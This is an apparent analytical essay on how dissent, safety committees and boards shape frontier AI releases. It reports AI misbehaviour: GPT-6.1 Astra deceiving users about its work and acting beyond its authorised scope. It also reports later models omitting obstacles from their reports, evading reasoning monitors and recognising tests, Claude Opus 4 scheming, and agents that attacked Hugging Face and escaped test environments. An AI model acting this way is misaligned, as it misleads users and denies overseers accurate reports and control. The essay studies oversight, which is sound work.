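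In October 2025, Altman said that ChatGPT would soon allow erotica for age-verified adults. The same day, OpenAI announced a council of eight outside experts to advise it on users' wellbeing. In January 2026, OpenAI told the council that it planned to go ahead with the feature, known as adult mode, and the advisers unanimously opposed it, The Wall Street Journal reported that March.

They worried that people would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get access to it. There was some evidence for the second worry. According to the Journal, OpenAI's system for estimating age had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults.

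By then, OpenAI had postponed adult mode more than once. In March, it said it still believed in treating adults like adults, but that getting the feature right would take longer and other work was more urgent. OpenAI thus accepted a delay but not the advisers' argument, since they had objected to the feature itself and not just its timing.

OpenAI then gave up the plan. *OpenAI abandons plans for adult chatbot amid internal and investor concerns* reports that some employees had questioned whether the feature suited the company's mission, and that one senior employee reportedly resigned over it. Investors were also uneasy, partly because Grok, xAI's rival model, had drawn criticism for producing fake nude images of people.

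The advisers got the result they wanted, but it is hard to say how much they contributed to it. They had no vote, and OpenAI apparently intended to continue after hearing from them. By the time it stopped, it was also facing doubts from staff and investors, an unreliable age check and a competitor's scandal. Most likely, the feature became harder to justify as objections accumulated, and the advisers' objections were one part of that. Adult mode was also a product feature, not a new model, and OpenAI could drop it without falling behind on anything it considered central.

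### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest case of a lab stopping a launch came on 28 September 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after the August pause over its hacking ability, and planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. In the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported that the company was dropping the GPT-6.1 Astra release because its researchers had raised concerns during internal testing.

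Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, and wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also had a problem with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", meaning that it would continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

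The two faults make each other worse. For example, a model asked to tidy a shared calendar might also cancel a meeting through a colleague's account. The user can restore the meeting if the model reports the cancellation, but otherwise nobody may notice until people fail to turn up.

Jain also explained why OpenAI found the second fault difficult to remove. A model that stops to ask at every obstacle is not much use. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) quotes her as saying that OpenAI wanted to find "the right line between staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness". The persistence that made GPT-6.1 Astra more capable was therefore part of what made it unsafe, and someone who wanted to launch could have pointed to it as an improvement.

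Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release. Both descriptions are partly right, because OpenAI did not ship this version but said it would keep using the same underlying model for later versions of GPT-6, according to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. The objection therefore stopped a release, but the company lost much less than a whole model's worth of training.

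#### Who made the decision

The public record shows a team's finding followed by a company decision, but no lone dissenter. Zeff and Beaumont both attribute the concerns to unnamed "researchers". Jain explained the decision, but none of the reports says she made it or had to overcome anyone who wanted to launch. Under the Preparedness Framework, the final choice was Altman's or his designee's.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the researchers and executives disagreed. The researchers may have fought for weeks to stop the launch, or they may equally have shown the results to executives who agreed at once. The reports also wouldn't show whether one researcher noticed the deception first and persuaded the rest of the team.

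No written capability threshold seems to have forced the decision either. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

OpenAI has not published the scores or said what threshold it used. The company's 2025 promise to treat deception as a reason to block a launch fits the case well, though Jain's quoted remarks don't mention it. If the promise mattered, the testers who found GPT-4o slightly off in 2025 may have made it easier for their colleagues to object 17 months later.

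#### Pressure from outside

The announcement came one day before DevDay, OpenAI's annual conference for developers. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, thought the company might have announced GPT-6.1 Astra there. Jackson reported that some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models.

The timing would also have made it especially awkward for OpenAI to launch a model that its own staff considered more deceptive. Its training pause over the agents on government websites had begun only the week before, and Altman had publicly called for the industry to slow down. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was due at a White House meeting about AI on the day of DevDay, according to Beaumont.

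On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. For example, it had invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's own tests of deception.

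These pressures make it harder to credit the researchers alone. In a year with less pressure, the same test results might have led to a launch with a warning label. Some people suspected OpenAI of advertising how powerful its models were, but Jackson doubted this, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems.

OpenAI also had less to lose by waiting than the timing suggests. Customers already had a strong new model, GPT-6 Astra, which was only 25 days old. OpenAI could also still present its new always-on agents, called dots, at DevDay because they ran on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI (2026) noted this in an appendix it added to that model's safety report that day.

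### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

The researchers' objection stopped only one model in the 6.1 series, and OpenAI went on releasing smaller models. It updated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 7 October, and on 26 October it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so its customers waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a better top model.

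It is less clear that the new model was safer. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main findings of OpenAI's safety report. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, so OpenAI seems to have undone the general decline that Jain described. But the new model was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work, which is uncomfortably close to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

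OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The model was also less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training). The company adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses and applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

Mowshowitz thought even an equal score on the alignment tests was bad news, because he considered GPT-6 Astra badly misaligned already and expected such tests to become more misleading as models learn to recognise them. This is a fair criticism of the standard OpenAI appears to have used, because if each model only has to match the last one, a fault accepted in one release can be accepted in every later one.

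OpenAI has not published GPT-6.1 Astra's results alongside GPT-6.2 Astra's, so nobody outside the company can check how much it achieved in the seven weeks. A researcher who opposed releasing GPT-6.1 Astra for hiding what it had done could have objected to GPT-6.2 Astra on similar grounds, but it is not known whether anyone did.

### Objections at other labs

Google overruled its reviewers in early 2023, while rushing to answer ChatGPT with its own chatbot, Bard. *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (New York Times, 2023) reports that two employees who reviewed AI products tried to stop the launch because they thought Bard made false and dangerous statements. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Bloomberg, 2023) reports that one employee found that Bard's advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash, and another found that its advice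 on scuba diving could kill someone.

The reviewers at Google concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard wasn't ready. Their director changed the document before it went to senior leaders. She told reporters that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks, and that a group of senior leaders made the decision. That group approved Bard as a limited experiment, and Google opened it to the public in March.

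Calling Bard an experiment weakened the reviewers' objection that it wasn't ready, because an experiment isn't expected to be a finished product. The FDA had sidestepped its advisers' objection to aducanumab in a similar way. The Bard case also shows how much an objection's effect can depend on who passes it on. The two reviewers had specific evidence and the right job titles, but senior leaders read an edited version of their argument.

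In 2025, Anthropic received a blunter warning about an early version of Claude Opus 4, which it had given to Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company, because of how often it found the model scheming and deceiving. Anthropic published the advice in the safety report that accompanied the model's launch in May.

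Anthropic did not release that early version. It said that the problem came largely from the model's willingness to follow harmful instructions, and that further training had reduced deception to about the level of other companies' models. But it acknowledged that nobody had repeated Apollo's exact tests on later versions. Apollo's warning came while Anthropic was still training the model, so Anthropic could address the problem without cancelling a release. Anthropic's own staff had seen the same behaviour, so it is impossible to tell how much difference the warning made.

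Meta's best-known dispute concerned chatbots for social media. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that employees in several departments had warned that the company's AI companions would engage in sexual role-play, including with users who said they were under 18. Meta called the newspaper's tests manufactured, but afterwards restricted what accounts registered to minors could do. As with the GPT-4o update, public embarrassment seems to have prompted a change that internal warnings had not.

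There is less evidence about xAI. CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of its small safety team had left in the weeks before Grok's fake nude images caused an international scandal. Their departures don't show that any of them had opposed a particular release.

### Delays with no known objector

A lab can delay a release without anyone having objected to it. In July 2025 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the company's open-weight model, which people would be able to download and run on their own computers. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reports that this was the second delay in about four weeks. Analytics Insight's *OpenAI pulls brakes on open weight AI model* quotes Altman's reason, that "once weights are released, they can't be recalled". OpenAI did more safety tests and released the model in August. Someone inside the company who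 had doubts may have prompted the delay, but Altman could easily have thought of it himself.

Anthropic has also held models back. It finished training an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but kept it for further safety testing, and ChatGPT reached the public first. More recently, it offered Claude Mythos only to approved organisations, which Kobie compares with OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. There is no public record of an employee changing the leadership's mind in either case.

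### Evidence, timing, rank and cost

| Case | Who objected | Their evidence | When | Cost of waiting | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, 2023 | Two reviewers, other staff | Examples of dangerous answers | Just before launch | High: ChatGPT was far ahead | Google launched it as an experiment |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Safety staff | Too little time to test | With a launch date set | A missed date, just before Google's conference | OpenAI launched it on time |
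| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Apollo Research | Measured deception | During training | Low | Anthropic trained the model further |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Some expert testers | It felt slightly off | Just before launch | Very low | OpenAI launched it, then withdrew it |
| Adult mode, 2026 | Outside advisers, some staff | Risks to minors and of dependence | Months before launch | A lost product | OpenAI delayed it, then dropped it |
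| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Researchers | Worse results than the last model | Days or weeks before launch | A lost launch near DevDay | OpenAI cancelled it |

How much OpenAI stood to lose by holding back a release explains its decisions less than one might expect. It launched the GPT-4o update in 2025 despite objections, although a delay would have done it almost no harm because hundreds of millions of people were already using the previous version without complaint. Yet it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a much more important release.

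The objectors had different kinds of evidence. The researchers who tested GPT-6.1 Astra could show that it did worse than its predecessor on tests the company already used, and Apollo also had measurements. The people who tested the GPT-4o update had only an impression, and the safety staff in 2024 could point only to a shortage of time. A comparison with the previous model is especially useful to an objector because colleagues only have to agree that the new model shouldn't be worse, without settling how safe a model must be.

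Google's reviewers had concrete examples and still lost, so good evidence isn't enough. They objected when people at Google felt the company was losing to a rival. OpenAI's researchers objected after a summer of embarrassing incidents, when their chief executive was already asking for a slower pace. With so few cases, we can't tell how much the outcomes depended on the strength of the evidence and how much on the mood of the company.

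Early objections should be more likely to succeed, since there is more time to fix the fault, and Apollo's experience fits this. But OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra days or weeks before its planned release. The launch date wasn't public, which may have helped, because cancelling an unannounced product disappoints fewer people than breaking a promise to customers.

Rank probably mattered in ways mostly missing from the public accounts. Murati could hold back a product herself. Jain was prepared to defend the GPT-6.1 Astra decision in public, whereas the director above Google's reviewers disagreed with them. A junior tester's best chance may therefore be to convince the head of safety, who can speak to executives as a near equal. There is no good evidence in any of these cases that a junior person acting alone changed the result.

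### Objections that leave no trace

The objections that become public are a poor sample of all objections. Suppose a tester notices that a model deceives users and persuades the training team to fix it before anyone has set a launch date. The model then ships and behaves well, so there is no cancelled launch to report, no mistake for the company to explain and no reason for an angry employee to call a journalist. This may be the most common way for one person to change a release, but outsiders would almost never hear of it.

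Failed objections can go unreported just as easily. Even if a reviewer was right, the public may never hear about the objection when the harm is slow or hard to trace to one model. So counting the known successes and failures gives no useful estimate of how often dissent works.

Each kind of source is also biased in its own way. Employees who talk to reporters are often the ones who lost the argument. Companies prefer to describe decisions that make them look careful, and OpenAI had good reason to want to look careful just before a White House meeting. Its account of the GPT-4o update is more believable than most because it admits an error, although millions of people had already seen the error by then.

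A lab could improve the record without naming anyone by stating, with each safety report, how many reviewers opposed the release, what worried them, and what the company changed in response. Even a statement that nobody objected would be informative, especially if a former employee later contradicted it.

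## What boards and their safety committees can enforce

Most of the people who objected to those launches could only ask for a delay, but a board of directors can order one and replace a chief executive who refuses. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop a release even if every executive supports it.

### The powers of OpenAI's committee

The SSC began in May 2024 as an advisory body that made recommendations to OpenAI's full board (OpenAI, 2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member. Fortune (2024) suggested that his role could draw scrutiny because Jan Leike, a leader of the company's safety work, had just resigned and accused OpenAI of neglecting safety for "shiny products". Altman left that September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, now chaired the committee, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone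 and Nicole Seligman. The Verge's *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* reported that the committee, along with the full board, could now delay a launch.

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have challenged the change, and both set conditions for letting it proceed.

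Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The committee could arguably use this power against a danger that no threshold covers, such as slow damage to public debate. On safety and security questions, its members must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' profits, so they can't treat lost revenue as a reason against delaying a release.

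OpenAI has not said how many SSC members must agree, and it has not published the September 2024 board resolution that gives the committee its authority. Unless a corporation chooses another rule, Delaware law lets a committee act by a majority vote of the members present, as long as a majority of the committee attends. The SSC had four members before Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September 2026. If nobody has left, it has five, and under that rule three votes would decide a question at a full meeting.

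The published terms also leave unclear whether a release needs the committee's approval or goes ahead unless the committee stops it. One clause lets the committee halt a release, which suggests a model ships unless a majority votes to stop it. Another promises a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety, which suggests a model waits until a majority votes yes. If one member is away and the other four split evenly, a motion to halt the release fails and the model ships, whereas a motion to approve it fails and the two objectors have blocked the model. OpenAI has not published the contract. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a repost of a TechCrunch article, reports that the committee has the final say on releases, which fits the approval rule better.

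### Two formal requests for delay

In November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the SSC had ever held up a release, because its proceedings were confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). Six months later he answered the question in court, where Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was suing Altman and the company over its turn towards profit.

Kolter testified at the trial that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", as Lopatto and Field (2026) reported for The Verge. Not For Private Gain quotes more of the transcript, in which Kolter said the committee had many other times asked for information or more data before its final review, and that this had also delayed models. He also testified that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

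This is the best public evidence that a board committee has delayed a frontier model. But neither account reveals which two models were delayed, how long the delays lasted, what worried the committee or whether its members agreed. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it asked for a delay only when they were already half willing. The testimony also suited OpenAI, which was defending its safety record in court, although Kolter gave it under oath.

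Asking questions may be more useful to a lone dissenter than seeking a formal delay. A formal request presumably needs a majority, but any member can ask why a test is missing. If the launch team takes a week to answer, and the committee won't finish its review until it does, one member has delayed the release by a week.

Ordinary boards also question managers more often than they oppose them. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013), by Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach, draws on detailed minutes from 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive on only 2.5% of the issues they discussed, but asked for more information or an update on 8%. Management gave them a single option on 99% of issues. Those companies were not deciding whether to release a dangerous technology, so the figures are only a rough guide to the SSC. Still,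 they suggest that two formal delays in about 20 months is not an especially timid record for a board committee.

### What Paul Christiano can do alone

Christiano had been unusually explicit about his fears about AI when he joined the SSC. At OpenAI he had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He left in 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and later helped the US government evaluate AI models. He will keep advising the government, but will recuse himself from its work on OpenAI, so he can't use that job to press the company.

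In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year, and 15% within three years. He called these numbers subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. They imply a risk of about 11% over the following two years if the first year passes without such a loss.

Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. That does not make him a dissenter on the committee, since he also wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously its other members took the problem, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

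His estimates don't show how he would vote on a particular model either. Suppose OpenAI accounts for a quarter of the 4%, all of it from ten major releases a year. Each release would then carry an average risk of 0.1%, but the risk would probably be concentrated in one or two of them. Someone with Christiano's views could readily approve eight releases and strongly oppose the ninth.

Much of the danger Christiano describes could also arise before any release. He worries that AI systems will soon do AI research by themselves, with each generation quickly building a more capable one. A lab could start this process with a model it never releases. The SSC oversees development as well as deployment, but the only drastic measure specifically listed among its published powers is halting a release. To stop a training run, Christiano might first have to persuade his colleagues that the committee has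 the authority.

The table assumes that the SSC and the nonprofit's board follow Delaware's usual voting rules.

| Action | Whose agreement Christiano would need |
|---|---|
| Ask for missing evidence before a review | Nobody's, though management can ignore a question that the committee doesn't back |
| Argue against a plan at the company's board meetings | Nobody's, but he has no vote there |
| Delay or halt a release | Two other SSC members, if all five attend |
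| Get the committee its own staff | The company's, or a majority of the nonprofit's board if the company refuses |
| Remove one of the company's directors | A majority of the nonprofit's board |

Christiano's expertise could matter more than his vote. Kolter is also a machine-learning researcher, while Nakasone is a retired general and Seligman is a lawyer and former media executive. If the two researchers agreed that a test was inadequate, they would need only one more vote.

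### Two boards with mostly the same members

The Not For Private Gain campaign counted ten directors on the nonprofit's board in September 2026, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had added two of them that July, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both men's banks are OpenAI customers. The campaign counted six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

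Christiano joined only the nonprofit's board. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The nonprofit's board now has 11 directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. A majority vote to remove a company director would need at least four of those nine to vote against a colleague.

Three of the SSC's five members, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, also sit on the company's board, so Kolter and Christiano can't form a majority without one of them. A director who has approved the company's plans for the year may find it awkward to halt a launch those plans depend on. The rule against considering profits applies to all five members, but a member who has recently seen a revenue forecast may still be influenced by it.

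The states tried to reduce the overlap between the two boards. The Delaware Department of Justice gave the nonprofit a year to have at least two directors, including the SSC's chair, who were not on the company's board (*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Christiano's appointment meets that condition. California's agreement is stricter if read literally, because it calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed it.

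SSC members serve part-time. According to Lopatto and Field, Kolter testified that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, but those people work for the company the committee is supposed to check. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

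The nonprofit's board could fix this. The company must provide the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. Two analysts who reported only to the SSC could rerun a doubtful calculation or read test transcripts before a meeting. Without them, a member with a full-time job elsewhere has to rely on management's summary.

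### What the committee hears, and from whom

The SSC can't act on a danger it hasn't been told about. OpenAI's staff had several warnings before its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, a team noticed in May that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but didn't understand the significance. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking skills, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed such tests three days later. OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible about a week after the attack, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly.

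There is no public record of whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee the investigation, so its members evidently knew about the attack by then. If they had heard nothing before that, even a unanimous committee would have had no reason to intervene in June. If they had heard about the warnings and done nothing, the failure would have been the committee's inaction rather than a lack of information.

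Staff did not see the importance of some of what happened in May and June, so no sensible reporting rule would have brought it to a committee. But the server crash was a plain fact, and a rule that staff must tell the SSC whenever an agent gets out of its test environment would apply even if they misjudged how much the escape mattered.

Directors can also learn things by talking to employees. In October 2026, a week after OpenAI fired them from its safety and alignment staff, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the SSC in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company's handling of the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable and, according to the letter, had discussed this with board members and senior executives. The three denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the company's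 rules as they stood. The letter gives only their side, and they did not say that OpenAI fired them for talking to directors. Still, employees who no longer know what is allowed may decide not to talk to directors.

Outside assessors can also inform the SSC. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests, due to begin in early December 2026. OpenAI may ask Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, to redact its public report, but the SSC will receive the complete version. Transluce can also bring disagreements about access directly to the SSC. The SSC will get an independent assessment, but only of the models and documents OpenAI chooses to share, and OpenAI must approve the people doing the work.

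### How OpenAI's board lost in November 2023

OpenAI's earlier board had no SSC, but it could dismiss the chief executive. When it did, the decision was reversed in less than a week.

The directors' distrust of Altman had grown partly out of skipped safety reviews. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve important releases. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 in its search engine, Bing, on users in India before the joint board had approved it. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, Keach Hagey reports that an employee told one of OpenAI's independent directors about the test in a hallway, as the director was leaving a six-hour board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it.

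Rosie Campbell, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the model had not posed a huge risk. She objected because the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Diane Vaughan's account of the shuttle disasters supports her reasoning.

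The board had other complaints about what it was told. Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, testified that the entire board had voiced extreme concern because nobody had notified it before ChatGPT's release (Field and Lopatto, 2026). Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo and had misrepresented the legal department's position. Musk's lawyers argued that Altman had released that model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. An expert witness for Musk thought no board could accept such conduct if the lawyers proved it, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

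On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were McCauley, D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Ilya Sutskever, who was also the company's chief scientist, and the other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman. A majority of six is four, so any one of the four could have prevented the removal by refusing to support it. According to Lopatto (2026), Altman testified that he called the planned blog post "a terrible way to execute it" and that the directors told him it was too late to stop.

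More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever signed it too. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the new board.

The letter doesn't show that nearly everyone at OpenAI thought the directors were wrong about Altman's honesty. Campbell testified that she had believed his return was the best way to keep the company from falling apart. Many employees also owned shares that would have lost value if the company had collapsed. The directors had given employees almost no explanation and had not secured the support of Microsoft, whose computers OpenAI ran on.

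That dispute was about a chief executive, not a release. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the removal came from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety. An order to delay a model should be much easier to enforce, since the company only has to hold the model back and few employees would change jobs over a three-week wait. But if a chief executive ignored the order, the board's remaining option would be dismissal, which failed in 2023. An SSC member who wants to halt a launch over management's strong objections would be wise to ask beforehand how staff and the company's largest partners would react.

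### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic also gives people with no financial stake in the company power over management, but that power is much less direct. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described publicly in 2023, holds a special class of shares that lets it choose a growing number of Anthropic's directors and eventually a majority. Its trustees select their own successors. Christiano was one of the first five trustees and left in 2024 when he joined the government.

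Apart from approving certain Risk Reports, the trustees have no direct say over a release. A trustee who thought a launch was too dangerous would normally have to persuade the other trustees to replace directors. The new directors would then have to persuade the rest of the board to overrule the chief executive. That could take months, whereas the SSC could stop a model at one meeting.

The Trust has an advantage because its members have no duty to run Anthropic's business, while most of the people charged with checking OpenAI also sit on its board. But directors appointed by the Trust have to consider shareholders' interests along with the company's public mission. OpenAI's directors must put shareholders' interests aside when they decide on safety.

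Listing Anthropic's shares on a stock exchange does not by itself end the Trust's power, because public investors do not buy the special class of shares. But companies often rewrite their charters when they list, and the Trust's power would then depend on the new text. Under the original arrangement, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. A listing could make that majority harder to assemble if the shares end up spread among thousands of investors. It could also make more shareholders want to change the Trust, because they would see the share price fall on the day the company announced a delay.

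OpenAI faces the same uncertainty because it may list its shares in 2027. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights would survive a listing. The agreement with California requires advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority but doesn't give the state an explicit veto over the change.

### When outsiders can see who voted no

Chinese stock exchanges have required listed companies to disclose independent directors' dissenting votes. Wei Jiang, Hualin Wan and Shan Zhao studied these votes from 2004 to 2012 in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (2016). Directors with more to gain from a good reputation were more likely to dissent, and dissenters later received more seats on other boards and faced a lower risk of punishment by regulators.

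Dissent also improved how the companies were run, mostly because shareholders, lenders and regulators reacted to it. A director who lost the vote could still change the company's behaviour by alerting people outside the board. The study compares directors on the same board voting on the same proposals, so the results can't be explained by dissenters sitting on worse boards. But Chinese companies differ from American ones in many ways, and a lender can judge a questionable loan more easily than a biology test.

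The SSC lacks this source of influence as long as its votes stay secret. If Christiano had opposed a model and lost four to one, neither investors nor the public would know. California's agreement provides for regular meetings between the Attorney General's office and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee, but it doesn't require anyone to report a divided vote on safety.

American securities law fills part of this gap for listed companies. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations or policies, the company must disclose the disagreement and publish any letter the director wrote about it. If Anthropic listed its shares, a director appointed by its Trust could use this rule. Christiano probably couldn't, even if OpenAI's company listed its shares, because he is a director only of the nonprofit.

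## What dissenters can do outside the meeting

An employee who loses an argument over a release can still look for allies, go to the board or a regulator, speak publicly, or resign. Some of these options end the employee's influence over the next model.

### Leaving or staying

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that unhappy members of an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it from inside, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that makes people stay and complain when they could go. A credible threat to leave gives a complaint more weight, especially when it comes from someone who clearly doesn't want to go. But anyone who carries out the threat has no say in the next decision.

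Suppose a reviewer has a 5% chance of changing each release decision, about the same as one member of a five-person committee had under majority rule in the earlier example. If the reviewer expects to take part in ten more decisions, the chance of changing at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Resigning gives up that chance, so the resignation itself must have a substantial effect to be a better way of influencing releases than staying.

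Hirschman pointed out that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which deprives the organisation of its best critics. But dissenters who stay can lose influence. Hirschman drew on an account by James Thomson, a former White House official, of how President Johnson's administration treated officials who doubted the Vietnam War. Colleagues encouraged one of them, George Ball, to act as the in-house devil's advocate. His objections became predictable, and the others could feel that they had heard the opposing case. Officials in this position could also keep postponing resignation by telling themselves they would be more useful later.

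A threat to resign works best when the company can't easily replace the people making it. OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman back in November 2023 by threatening to leave together, and few of them had to leave. If a single reviewer makes the same threat over a launch, the company may simply let them go.

### Jan Leike and OpenAI's exit terms

Jan Leike co-led Superalignment, an OpenAI team that worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that he had for some time disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. In 2023, OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power.

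Leike's posts criticizing OpenAI drew wide attention, and 11 days later the company announced its Safety and Security Committee. The timing suggests a connection, but OpenAI did not credit Leike, and it had just begun training a new flagship model, which could also explain the timing. The posts had no known effect on a release, and OpenAI had already released GPT-4o four days earlier.

Leike's departure also had drawbacks. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team after he and its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, left, according to The Next Web. That October, the company also dissolved its AGI Readiness team when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Leike joined Anthropic, where he could influence a competitor's models but not the ones he had warned about. He did explain why he was leaving, whereas outsiders cannot tell from Johannes Heidecke's departure in 2026 whether he had opposed a launch.

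One reason for such silence became public on the day of Leike's criticism. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company and threatened to take back shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused anyway, expecting to lose about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said that he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Within a week, the company dropped the threat and told most former employees they were free of the promise.

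Few objections to a lab have changed its policy so quickly. The complaint was specific, documents supported it, and OpenAI could fix the problem without delaying a product. The change did not affect a release directly, but it made later objections easier, because people could now leave and explain why without risking their savings.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement terms to suppress warnings about risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators, to support open criticism, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, while many dangers from AI involve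 nothing illegal. Lawmakers later took up part of this argument. The letter did not ask any company to hold back a particular model, and no company is known to have done so because of it.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and had spent a total of three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. AP's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

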